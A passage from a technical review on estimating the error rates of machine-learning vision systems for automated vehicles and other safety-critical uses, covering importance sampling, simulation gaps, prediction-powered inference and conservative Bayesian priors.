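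Testers also cannot measure the bias once and subtract it from later results, because the bias can change. The Facebook survey was off by only a few percentage points in January 2021, but Bradley and colleagues found that its error grew until mid-May.

Developers can respond by tracking how often each condition occurs. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes how to turn these counts into new test requirements. After t tests of a condition without a failure, it estimates the failure probability as 1/(t + 2), the posterior mean under a uniform prior, and multiplies this by the condition's share of use. With 998 tests and a share of 1 percent, the condition contributes 10⁻⁵ to the overall risk. If its share rises to 10 percent, the contribution rises to 10⁻⁴, and returning it to 10⁻⁵ takes 9,000 more tests without a failure. The developer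 can run enough tests to hold the risk steady, run a fixed number at regular intervals to keep lowering it, or combine the two.

Tracking the listed conditions takes fairly little work because it requires no labels for the system's errors. It will miss a change within a condition, such as a new style of dark clothing at night. Old results can also hide such changes. CUBICS gives all past evidence equal weight, and Herd and colleagues acknowledge that this can make its estimates overconfident. If a system made 100 errors in its first 10,000 cases and then 100 in the next 1,000, the combined error rate would be 1.8 percent, although the current rate is 10 percent.

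Discounting old results would make the estimate respond faster to changes, but it would also throw away evidence that took years to collect. At very low error rates, a developer may not notice a change. If the rate rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, the developer needs about 300,000 freshly labelled random images for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one error.

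## Can simulation and targeted sampling reduce the testing needed?

A good detector easily handles almost all images in a random sample of driving. If it fails on one image in a million, testers need a million images, on average, to see one failure. They can try to reduce this number by drawing difficult images more often and correcting for it afterwards, or by using a simulator to produce artificial images of scenes they specify. Both methods can save a great deal of testing, but only if the testers already know something about where the system fails or how closely the simulated images match real ones.

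### Drawing difficult images more often

*Importance sampling* is the standard way to correct for an uneven sample. As before, u(x) is the probability of meeting input x in use, and t(x) is the probability of drawing it for the test. Testers choose t so that difficult inputs come up often, and run the system on n independent draws. They give each input the weight w(x) = u(x)/t(x), add up the weights of the inputs that the system gets wrong, and divide by n:

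p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) e(xᵢ),

where e(x) is 1 for an error and 0 for a right answer. If an input is 5,000 times as likely in the test as in use, an error on it counts as 1/5,000 of an error. On average the estimate equals the true error rate p, provided that the test could include every input on which the system fails. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states the same condition.

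The variance of the estimate is

(1/n) [ Σ u(x) w(x) e(x) − p² ].

In an ordinary random test, every weight is 1 and the bracket equals p − p². Importance sampling makes the bracket smaller by giving low weights to the inputs on which the system fails.

Suppose the sun shines straight into the camera in one image out of 10,000, and a detector fails on 1 percent of these images and on no others. Its error rate is 10⁻⁶. The testers take half of their images from the low-sun condition, so each of those has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The detector then fails on half a percent of all sampled images, and weighting these errors gives 0.005 × 0.0002 = 10⁻⁶, the true error rate. The variance per image falls from about 10⁻⁶ to 1.99 × 10⁻¹⁰. To estimate the rate with a standard error of 10 percent, the testers need about 20,000 images instead of the 100 million needed in an ordinary random test,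 a reduction by a factor of 5,000.

### When the sampling scheme misses some failures

The example assumed that the detector never fails without low sun. Suppose it actually fails on nine in a million images without low sun, perhaps because it overlooks people under large umbrellas. Its true error rate is then 10⁻⁵. A test of 20,000 images contains about 10,000 without low sun, and there is a 91 percent chance that the detector gets all of those right. The testers would then see about 100 errors, all with low sun, and report a rate of 10⁻⁶ with a 95 percent interval from about 0.8 to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. The true rate is ten times the estimate and far outside the interval, but the testers could not tell this from their data.

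If one umbrella error did turn up, its weight of 2 would add 10⁻⁴ to the estimate, a hundred times the rate from low sun. So the estimate is right on average, but it is much too low in most tests and much too high in a few.

Arief, Bai and colleagues proved in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) that the error can be large even when the estimate looks precise. In their example, one normally distributed quantity decides whether the system fails. It could be scene brightness, measured in standard deviations from the average. The system fails above γ (too bright) and below −kγ (too dark), but the testers know only about the bright failures and centre their sampling on γ. With γ = 4.75 and k = 0.9, the true failure rate is 1.06 × 10⁻⁵. A test with 10,000 draws will almost certainly give about 1.02 × 10⁻⁶, about a tenth of the true rate,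 with a 95 percent interval that extends only about 5 percent either side of the estimate. Only about one draw in 10¹⁹ lands among the dark failures, and it would have a weight of at least 50 trillion.

The error isn't always this large. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) gives a case where an estimate of the rate from 1,000 draws is almost certainly about 46 percent too low. Methods that automatically adjust the sampling as they run can also miss failures. In an experiment in *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025), one such method missed one of three failure regions. The researchers could see the error because they had also run 100 million ordinary samples, but importance sampling is meant to make such large runs unnecessary. Sampling from a distribution with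 more frequent extreme values revealed the missing region.

No sampling scheme can reduce the testing needed without outside knowledge about where the system fails. If all images are divided into a million groups that are equally common in use, any scheme gives at least one group no more than a millionth of the draws. If the system fails on every image in that group and no others, its error rate is 10⁻⁶, and the testers need about three million draws for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one error, as in the zero-failure bound. Importance sampling can beat this bound only when the testers have good reason to believe that the system doesn't fail on the images they rarely draw.

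Simulation and targeted sampling can sometimes reduce the testing needed. Arief, Bai and colleagues consider systems for which any condition more extreme than one that causes a failure also causes a failure. If a car avoids a crash when another vehicle cuts in 10 metres ahead at a certain speed, it should also avoid one at 15 metres and the same speed. Each success therefore rules out failures in milder conditions, and testers can sample from the conditions that remain. The resulting estimate of the failure rate is, on average, no lower than the true rate. The assumption is plausible for distances and speeds, but much less so for pixels, because images have no natural order from mild to extreme.

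### Savings in published tests

In *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022) applied importance sampling to MicronNet, a traffic-sign classifier with 98.7 percent accuracy. They took one correctly classified image of each type of sign, added random noise to every pixel, and estimated how often MicronNet then got the sign wrong. To decide what to sample, they trained a small network to predict which images MicronNet would misclassify, searched for the most likely noise patterns in the predicted failure region, and drew new images around those patterns.

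They estimated an error rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁶. Reaching a relative error of 10 percent took about 419,000 images, 43 times fewer than the 18.2 million needed with ordinary sampling. With weaker noise, which made errors rarer, the reduction was 659-fold, although they calculated the ordinary sample size in that case and didn't run the test. For crashes in a simulated lane-change scenario, which occurred at a rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁵, the reduction was only 2.4-fold.

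The traffic-sign estimate could easily be too low. The search for noise patterns ran for 72 hours and stopped after the first 100, although there were far more. The researchers also ran 100,000 ordinary random samples and saw one error, which is compatible with any rate from 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.6 × 10⁻⁵. This range is too wide to show whether the 100 patterns covered most of the failures. The version of the method that aims for an upper estimate gave a rate 14 times higher. All of these rates apply to artificial noise on a few dozen pictures, not to signs on a road.

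A better-checked result for driving behaviour came a year later. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a network to control the traffic around an automated car. The other vehicles usually drove normally, but at selected moments the network set the probability that one of them would make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. Because the researchers knew both this probability and the manoeuvre's probability in normal driving, they could calculate how much weight to give each crash.

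In targeted simulations of a two-lane highway, the car crashed in 3.21 out of 1,000 drives of 400 metres, compared with 1.58 out of ten million in normal traffic. Estimating the normal crash rate to within 30 percent took 91,000 targeted drives on average instead of 190 million normal ones, or about 2,100 times fewer. Feng and colleagues also simulated 234 million drives in normal traffic, and the crash rate agreed with the weighted results from the targeted drives. They needed this check because another way of training the network gave a crash rate that was too low.

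Feng and colleagues then drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, while normal traffic would have required more than 20 million on each. But the study varied the road layout and how other vehicles moved, not what the scene looked like, so it gives no error rate for the car's vision software. They suggest that others could extend the method to weather, given enough recorded data.

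### The gap between simulated and real images

For a limit of 10⁻⁶, testers with a fast simulator may not need importance sampling. *SaLF* (2025), which presents a program for reconstructing and re-rendering recorded drives, lists a speed of 11.8 frames a second for simulating a laser scanner with an older program, UniSim. At that speed, three million frames take about three days. A limit of 10⁻⁹ would require three billion frames, which would take eight years on one machine, so importance sampling would help much more than it does for 10⁻⁶.

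But these frames show only how the system performs on simulated data. Let d be the probability that the system gets a real image wrong but would get the simulated version of the same scene right. Every error on a real image either also occurs on the simulated version or counts towards d, so

real error rate ≤ simulated error rate + d,

provided that the simulated scenes have the same mix as the real ones. A simulated error rate of 10⁻⁹ is little use if d could be 10⁻³.

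To measure d, testers can rebuild real scenes in the simulator and run the system on both versions. If the system is never wrong on a real image and right on its simulated version, the upper bound on d after n independent pairs is about 3/n. Showing that d is below 10⁻⁶ therefore takes about three million real images, which would be enough to test the system directly without the simulator.

The simulator even makes the test slightly larger, because the simulated error rate counts towards the limit. If the testers divide the limit and the 5 percent risk equally between the two terms, they need 7.4 million pairs, the same number as for comparing two versions of a network. If they run so many simulations that the simulated rate is almost zero, they still need slightly more than three million. As in that comparison, most pairs need no labelling, but someone must still record the real scenes and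 rebuild them in the simulator.

So simulation saves real data only if the testers can get d without a new measurement in the same conditions. For example, they might measure d on ordinary streets and assume it is no larger when a child runs out from behind a van, which they can't film thousands of times. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2021), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, consider it unclear whether anyone can build a simulator accurate enough for risk estimates and justify treating it as equivalent to the real world.

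Rare conditions are more manageable. If a condition makes up one in 10,000 images, a gap of 1 percent within it adds only 10⁻⁶ to the overall error rate, and about 300 pairs are enough to show that the gap is no larger. Testers could stage or film that many pairs. Common conditions need millions of real images, which a fleet can record.

Published comparisons of real and simulated images are much too small to show that d is near 10⁻⁶. The SaLF paper compared the objects detected, movements predicted and paths planned by driving software on real and rendered versions of 187 highway recordings. Even if the outputs agreed on all 187, that would show only that they differ on fewer than about 1.6 percent of such recordings. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that purely simulated camera images matched real ones poorly, and that this contributed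 to differences in how the vehicle drove. Mixing real and virtual elements narrowed the gap on every measure.

A system may also give the same answer on a real image and its generated version for different reasons. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, using street scenes from KITTI and images from ten generators. They used three networks: one that chooses a steering angle, one that marks the drivable road and one that marks lane lines. For each image, they searched for a small change to the pixels that would shift the network's output by a set amount. The pixels that had to change show which parts of the image the output depends on. They compared maps of these pixels for the real and generated versions of each scene.

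Generators whose images produced more similar outputs did not reliably produce more similar maps. The correlation was weak at best and inconsistent across the three networks. A steering network might output the right angle based on the lane markings in the real image, but based on an artefact in the sky in the generated one. Such a difference doesn't change the error rate on the compared scenes, but it makes it riskier to assume that a small d will stay small in other scenes. Simulation saves real data only under that assumption. Safaei and colleagues present their method as a diagnostic, not a safety certificate.

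The gap also depends on the network. A new version may be sensitive to details that did not affect the old one, such as the texture of rendered asphalt, so testers would have to measure d again after an update.

### Finding failures without measuring their rate

Many testing tools search for failures without estimating how common they are. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025) used an image generator to produce road scenes that might cause errors in an object detector, and 6.58 percent of them did. This is not an error rate on the road, because the search doesn't measure how often scenes like the failing ones occur there. If they were a thousand times rarer on the road than in the search, they would add about 7 × 10⁻⁵ to the real error rate, and if they were a million times rarer, about 7 × 10⁻⁸.

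A better search finds more failures, so the failure rate it produces mostly reflects the quality of the search. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a generator produced sensor errors that made simulated cars collide in up to 21.34 percent of cases. It covered about 80 percent of the range of failures, and the ones it missed involved rare movements. According to *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), common search methods usually explore only a limited part of the failure space. A search that finds no failures is therefore only weak evidence that the system has none.

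Testers can turn a search for failures into an estimate of the failure rate if they know how likely each case is in the search and in use, because they can then calculate the weights. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) does this mathematically for diffusion models, a common type of image generator, by showing that steering the generator towards failures is a form of importance sampling from its original distribution. But the weighted results estimate how often the unsteered generator would produce failures. Nobody knows how often a camera would record each of the generator's images, so this rate can differ from the real one by any amount.

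Search is still useful for deciding what to test. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 18 artificial corruptions of each of 1,000 images to predict which images would fail in physical tests. It ranked the images by how much probability a classifier still gave to the right answer, then compared the ranking with results from photographs of the same images on a screen or on paper. Across 44 classifiers, the 20 percent of images ranked riskiest accounted for an average of 67 percent of failures in mild screen tests and 45 percent in mild print tests. Choosing the images on which the classifier was least confident before any corruption found 58 and 36 percent of the failures, respectively.

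A developer looking for faults to fix would find many of them with a fifth of the work. But a tester who treated the other 80 percent of images as safe would miss a third of the screen failures and more than half of the print failures. To estimate the overall failure rate, the tester would also have to check a random sample of the low-risk images and weight each group's failure rate by the group's size.

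### Combining a few labels with many predictions

*Prediction-powered inference* aims to save labels by letting a program predict most of them. For a vision test, let Yᵢ be 1 if the system is wrong on image i and 0 if it is right, and let f be another program's prediction of Y. The other program might be a second detector that flags an error whenever it disagrees with the first. With N unlabelled images and n labelled ones, the estimate of the error rate, in the form that *PERRY* (2025) gives, is

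(1/N) Σ f(xⱼ) + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − f(xᵢ)).

The first average is the predicted error rate, and the second corrects it by the average mistake in the predictions on labelled images. If the two sets are separate, the variance is Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n. Predictions are easy to produce, so testers can make N very large, and almost all the uncertainty then comes from the correction.

A simulator can also supply the predictions. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines real robot trials with many simulated ones in this way. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a closely related method for automated cars, with simulations built from recorded drives. It shows that with the best weighting and unlimited simulations, the variance falls to 1 − ρ² times its original value, where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. A correlation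 of 0.9 would therefore cut the number of real samples needed by about 80 percent. The method estimates average performance, and Luo and colleagues say rare extremes are critical but not the focus of their work.

High correlations are much harder to reach when errors are rare. If flags are rare too, ρ² is approximately the share of errors that the program flags times the share of its flags that are correct. If it flags 90 percent of the errors and half of its flags are correct, ρ² is 0.45, and the testers need 45 percent fewer labels. But at an error rate of 10⁻⁶, half of the flags can be correct only if the program wrongly flags fewer than one image in a million. If it wrongly flagged one in a thousand, ρ² would be below 0.001, and the testers would save less than 0.1 percent of the labels.

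The usual interval can also be much too narrow. Suppose testers label 3,000 random images and the predictions are right every time. The correction and its estimated variance are then both zero, so the interval's width shrinks towards zero as testers add unlabelled images. But the program could still be missing errors on one image in 1,000. The upper bound on the rate of missed errors is 3/n, as it was for d, so a limit of 10⁻⁶ again requires about three million labelled images.

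*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested such intervals on records of 142,404 card payments, of which 223 were fraudulent. Each method used the labels of 2.5 percent of the payments, and the researchers repeated the test 1,000 times. When payments were chosen at random, the 95 percent intervals contained the true fraud rate 92.1 percent of the time, whether or not the method used predictions. When predictions also guided the choice of payments to label, the intervals contained the true rate only 63 to 82 percent of the time across the three methods tested.

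Wu and colleagues suspect that confidently wrong predictions contributed to this. The initial model gave 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1 percent, so the methods seldom selected them for labeling. When a test missed these frauds, both the estimated rate and its standard error were too low, as happens when importance sampling misses a failure region. Random samples avoided most of this problem but contained fewer than six frauds on average, too few for an interval based on the normal distribution.

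Small samples can make confidence intervals unreliable even without rare events. In simulations from *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), basic prediction-powered intervals contained the true value only about 87 percent of the time, rather than the intended 95 percent, when 10 percent of the data had labels. Two corrected versions came within about a percentage point of the target.

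Prediction-powered inference is more practical when errors are common. At an error rate of 1 percent, a program that flags 90 percent of the errors can wrongly flag about one image in 110 and still have half of its flags correct. A second detector could plausibly be that accurate, and a few thousand labelled images would contain enough errors to check it.

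## Can earlier evidence make up for missing test data?

Developers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may have run an earlier version for years, built similar products or followed a strict development process. The confidence intervals used so far don't take this knowledge into account. *Bayesian inference* does, by expressing it as a *prior*, a probability distribution for the error rate before the test. The test results then update the prior to give a *posterior*, the distribution after the test. A strong prior can save millions of test images, but it is hard to justify for a trained network, and when the error rate limit is very low, the result depends mostly on the prior.

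### How a prior and a test combine

Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability of each possible error rate by the probability of the test result at that rate, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. For an error rate p per image, the usual prior is a *beta distribution*, with density proportional to p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1). The assessor, who judges the evidence, chooses a and b. After k errors in n independent images, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters a + k and b + n − k. The prior therefore works like an earlier test with a errors and b correct answers.

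With a = b = 1, every error rate is equally likely before testing. After n images without an error, the probability that the rate is at most L is then 1 − (1 − L)ⁿ⁺¹. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is at most 1 percent takes 298 images, one fewer than the zero-failure bound requires, so an assessor with no prior opinion gains almost nothing from the Bayesian method.

For failures per hour, a *gamma distribution* plays the same part. Its density is proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ), and x failures in t₀ hours change a to a + x and b to b + t₀. Littlewood and Strigini used it to calculate the chance that a system with t₀ failure-free hours behind it will run for another t hours without failing:

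((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ.

Giving every failure rate equal weight (a = 1, b = 0) represents an assessor with no prior knowledge. After t₀ hours without failure, the chance of another t hours without failure is then t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50 percent, and the chance of another million is about 0.1 percent. For a 50 percent chance of another billion hours, the system must already have run for a billion without failure.

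They also asked what an assessor would have to believe beforehand to give the system an even chance of lasting another million hours after a test of only 1,000 hours. One prior that works has a = 0.11 and b = 837.2, but even before the test, it gives the system a 46 percent chance of lasting a million hours. The test raises this only to 50 percent. With a larger value of a, the test raises the chance even less. At a = 0.5, the chance is already 49.9 percent before the test.

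In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier paper after two decades and found its basic message still valid. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but it was now uncertain whether the test software was trustworthy and recognised every wrong answer. They stressed that the limit on what anyone can claim depends on the system and the evidence, and is not a fixed figure such as 10⁻⁴ failures per demand, as readers commonly thought. In a rewrite, they would put more weight on how confident an assessor can be in a claim. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was allowed to fail at most once in 10⁹ demands, compared with once in 10⁷ for the Sizewell B reactor twenty years earlier.

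### Stating only a few beliefs

A beta or gamma prior assigns a probability to every range of error rates, which is far more than most assessors can defend. An assessor might have good reasons to be 90 percent sure that the rate is at most 10⁻⁸ but no idea how to spread the other 10 percent across higher rates. When a test produces few errors or none, the conclusion can depend heavily on that spread.

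In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend. Many priors are consistent with those beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after the test.

Suppose the assessor is 90 percent sure that the error rate is at most 10⁻⁸ and wants to be 99 percent sure that it is at most 10⁻⁶. The least favourable prior puts the whole 90 percent at exactly 10⁻⁸, the highest rate the belief allows. It puts the other 10 percent just above 10⁻⁶, where a system breaks the limit but has the best chance of passing the test. Let ε be 10⁻⁸, L the limit of 10⁻⁶ and θ the prior confidence of 0.9. After n images without an error, the assessor's confidence that the system meets the limit is at least

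θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − L)ⁿ].

For a required confidence of c, this gives

n ≈ ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (L − ε).

The test here needs ln 11 divided by 9.9 × 10⁻⁷, or about 2.4 million images, compared with 4.6 million for a zero-failure test at 99 percent confidence. The odds that the system is good start at 9 to 1, and passing the test multiplies them by 11, giving 99 to 1.

The number of images depends strongly on the prior confidence:

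| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁸ | Error-free images needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6.9 million |
| 50% | 4.6 million |
| 90% | 2.4 million |
| 95% | 1.7 million |
| 98% | 0.7 million |
| 99% | none |

An assessor who is 99 percent confident before testing needs no test, because they already believe the conclusion. Starting at 98 percent instead of 90 reduces the test by 1.7 million images, though few people could say which figure describes their belief. If the assessor said 90 percent but the evidence justified only 50, the 2.4 million images would support 92 percent confidence instead of 99. However long the test, this prior belief can never support a claim below 10⁻⁸, because it doesn't distinguish between rates below that level.

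A favourable prior also increases the amount of extra testing needed after an error. Suppose the assessor can rule out error rates below 10⁻¹⁰ and the system makes one error. The assessor then needs 11.6 million images in the worst case, while an ordinary test that allows one error at 99 percent confidence needs 6.6 million. The difference arises because an error would be very unlikely if the system were as good as the assessor expected, so observing one is strong evidence that the system is worse. If the assessor can't set any lower bound on the rate, a single error reduces the worst-case confidence to zero.

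Even a prior that looks neutral can supply much of the evidence. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, considered software that must handle its next 46 demands with a probability of about 99 percent. With the uniform prior, in which every failure rate is equally likely, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough. They then kept only the probabilities this prior gives to three ranges of failure rates and took the worst case within each range. For this claim and two others that also need 4,602 demands under the uniform prior, the requirement rose to between 39,000 and 52,000, depending on the claim and where they divided the ranges. Assuming the uniform prior's smooth shape within each range had therefore reduced the required testing by roughly nine-tenths.

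In the same calculations, one failure could make the claim impossible to support, however many successes follow. This happens if the highest of the three ranges starts above a failure rate of about 0.02 percent, because the stated beliefs then can't rule out a system that narrowly misses the requirement.

Assessors can't reuse a worst-case prior for a different claim. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in an upper bound on the failure rate differs from the one that gives the highest average failure rate. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated each quantity with the prior meant for the other, and both results were too optimistic.

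### How many miles a prior can save

That paper is mainly about automated cars. Zhao and colleagues started from an often-cited study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The study put the rate for human drivers at 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. The RAND method requires 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 percent confidence that a car is at least this safe. An assessor who is already 90 percent sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver needs 69 million. One who is only 10 percent sure needs 476 million, because the worst-case analysis also accounts for the 90 percent chance that the car is not that safe.

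They then asked what happens when the developer updates the software or moves the car to another city. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a fatality. The new version needs no further miles if the assessor is certain that it is no worse than the old one. At 99 percent certainty it needs 19 million, and at 80 percent, 170 million.

The last figure is more than twice what the old version needed, because the assessor was 90 percent confident that the old version was a hundred times safer than a human, but believes only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one.

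A longer record for the old version reduces the miles required of the new version, but only up to a point. After enough failure-free miles, the most plausible explanation is that the old version was extraordinarily safe. A new version could easily be less safe than both the old version and a human driver, so the required miles start to rise again.

### When the tests may not be independent

These calculations all assume independent tests. Testers can correct for errors that cluster within clips if they know how strong the correlation is, but usually they only suspect that errors are correlated. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) includes that suspicion in the prior. Its model has two unknowns, the overall failure probability x and the probability λ that a test fails if the previous one failed.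 The tests are independent if λ equals x, and failures tend to occur in runs if λ is larger.

They proved that if the assessor gives any probability to such runs, worst-case confidence rises during a failure-free test, reaches a peak and then falls towards zero. It falls because a long run without failures eventually becomes easier to explain by clustering than by a low but non-zero failure rate. In the extreme case where λ is 1, the system gets either every test right or every test wrong, so a system with an overall failure probability just above 10⁻⁴ passes with a probability of almost 0.9999, whether the test has a thousand demands or a billion.

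Even a very small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the upper bound on failure probability. In Salako and Zhao's *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), 100,000 failure-free tests support a bound of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ at 99 percent confidence if the assessor is certain that the tests are independent. If the assessor gives clustering a probability of 0.35 percent, the bound rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher.

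The same reasoning changes the result for the assessor who is 90 percent sure of 10⁻⁸. If the assessor gives clustering a 1 percent chance, worst-case confidence in the limit of 10⁻⁶ can't exceed 0.9/0.91, or 98.9 percent, so no test is long enough to reach 99 percent. If the assessor gives it a 0.5 percent chance, about 3.2 million error-free images are enough to reach 99 percent, but after about 60 million the confidence would drop below that level again.

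If the software might contain no faults at all, more failure-free tests no longer reduce confidence, but confidence still levels off below 100 percent. Fault-free software is a realistic possibility for a simple reactor shutdown system but not for a pedestrian detector. A few failures can help, because a test that contains both failures and successes rules out the extreme case. Confidence can then eventually approach 100 percent, though usually only after a much longer test.

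Salako and Zhao write that an unreliable system might keep passing its tests because the test cases happen to be easy or because the checking procedure overlooks failures. Both problems occur in vision tests, and adding more images from the same source doesn't rule out either one.

### Failure logs that lack detail

Records from past operation often show that a system failed but not how. For an emergency-braking monitor, a failure could be a missed danger or a needless intervention. Even a complete recording may not show which it was, because once the car has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened if it hadn't.

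Counting every failure alike can make an assessment far too optimistic, even with the worst-case prior, as Salako and Muhammad (2026) showed in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. Their assessor is 90 percent sure that the total error rate is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ and wants 95 percent confidence in a looser bound. As long as the monitor makes no errors, the missing detail about failures makes no difference to the assessment.

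Once an error has occurred, knowing its type matters a great deal. The assessor's beliefs allow for a good monitor whose rare errors are all needless interventions. Such a monitor would never miss a danger, so in the worst case a single missed danger proves that the monitor isn't good, and no number of later successes restores the lost confidence. An assessor who knows only that an error occurred can't draw this conclusion and goes on counting successes as usual.

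Salako and Muhammad also considered an assessor who can justify a minimum rate for each type of error, which they set at 10⁻¹⁵. Confidence can then recover after an error, but slowly. If the error comes after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct classifications, the monitor needs roughly 10¹³ more to restore confidence, a thousand times as many as in the analysis without error types.

If a log doesn't record the type of every failure, the assessor can still use it safely by calculating the worst-case confidence for every possible division of the failures into types and keeping the lowest result. Two failures, for example, could be two missed dangers, two needless interventions, or one of each. This method can leave the assessor with no confidence, so a developer who plans to rely on fleet data has good reason to record the type of every failure from the start.

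### What could justify a strong prior for a trained network?

The most natural source of earlier evidence is a previous version of the system with a long record. In mechanical engineering, a series of small improvements, each followed by years of use, can build well-founded trust. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that this works as well for software, because in some large systems a late repair was as likely to make the program worse as better. Zhao and colleagues see the same problem in automated cars. Human drivers may have to take over less and less often for years, but this trend doesn't guarantee that the latest update, which is the one that will be on the road, is an improvement. Directly comparing the old and updated versions' answers on new images gives better evidence, but at a limit of 10⁻⁶ it takes millions of images.

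Similar products could also support a prior. Littlewood and Strigini treat each product of a development method as a trial that either meets its requirement or doesn't. If all n earlier products succeeded and the assessor had no opinion about the method beforehand, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). That is 92 percent after 10 successes and 99 percent after 98. Littlewood and Strigini consider even this optimistic, because nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are. The reasoning is also circular, since an earlier detector counts as a success at 10⁻⁸ only if someone has shown that it met 10⁻⁸, which takes the kind of test the prior was meant to shorten.

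Evidence about the development process is weaker still. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini noted that users of IEC 61508 still had no agreement on what following its practices shows about the finished system's reliability. They added that practices for avoiding and removing faults mainly support the belief that a program has no faults, rather than the belief that its failure rate is below some small number. A trained network is never free of faults in this sense, so process evidence can't support that belief about it.

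Salako and Muhammad suggest structured interviews in which experts turn test results, robustness checks and experience with comparable systems into probabilities. These interviews let others inspect the experts' judgement but don't supply the missing data. The vision studies that Salako and Muhammad cite include a comparison of 16 pedestrian detectors on six data sets, all of which showed persistent errors. This helps an assessor argue that the error rate is above zero, but gives no reason to believe it is below 10⁻⁸.

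Zhao and colleagues expect strong priors to come mainly from simple safety subsystems that don't use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional means. A mathematical proof about the network itself might also support a prior, if it covered the right property.

Priors are much easier to defend when the limit on the error rate is looser. If a new retinal screening program closely resembles one that made fewer than one error per 10,000 images over several years, an assessor might reasonably be 90 percent sure that the new program's error rate is also below 10⁻⁴. Showing with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is at most 10⁻³ would then take about 830 error-free images, instead of the 2,995 needed without a prior.

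### Letting safe operation earn the next stage

Developers can also collect the missing evidence in service by releasing the system on a small scale and expanding its use only after it has operated safely for long enough. Salako and Muhammad describe *confidence bootstrapping*, a 2022 proposal by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini that uses conservative Bayesian inference to set the size of each stage. Before every expansion, the assessor calculates a lower bound on the chance that the next stage will pass without a failure.

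Small first stages limit the damage if the system is worse than expected. A car that averages one dangerous failure per 10,000 hours has about a 10 percent chance of such a failure in a first stage of 1,000 hours. A fleet of these cars that drove a million hours before anyone reviewed the results would have about 100 such failures.

Without prior knowledge, though, expanding in stages mostly hides the risk. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a fleet that has driven a million hours without a failure has a 99 percent chance of driving about 10,000 more without one. If the developer keeps that 99 percent chance at every stage, the fleet needs about 230 stages to reach ten million hours. The chance of completing them all without a failure is 10 percent, the same as for a single expansion to ten million hours.

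A strong prior makes the plan much more attractive. If the assessor is 90 percent sure that the system would practically never fail, the fleet can double its failure-free hours with at least a 97 percent chance of no failure, instead of 50 percent. It can keep doubling with a total risk of a failure of no more than about 10 percent, until the total hours are so large that even a very low failure rate matters. But the early stages then depend almost entirely on an untested belief, and the people on the road bear the consequences if it is wrong.

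The main objection to staged deployment is that it exposes the public to a risk nobody has measured. A supervising human driver reduces the risk by an uncertain amount. Zhao and colleagues point out that drivers miss some dangerous situations and will probably become less alert as the system improves. Running the network in shadow mode first only delays the exposure until the network takes control.

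Littlewood and Strigini accept that society might set looser requirements early in a system's life. They regard this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which nobody should disguise by overstating the technical evidence. A developer who chooses staged deployment should therefore state how many failures the early stages could cause if the prior is wrong, and leave the decision to someone accountable to the public. Every substantial update requires the same decision again.

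## How far can the rest of the system relax the requirement on the vision component?

Later images, a second sensor or a pilot can catch many of a vision component's errors, so the limit on its error rate can be looser than the limit for the whole system. The calculated limit can be a thousand or more times looser, but most of that gain usually comes from assuming that errors are independent.

### From a hazard to a limit per image

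*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives such a limit for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A neural network looks for the sign in each camera image, and the system alerts the crew if the network detects it in at least six of 12 successive images.

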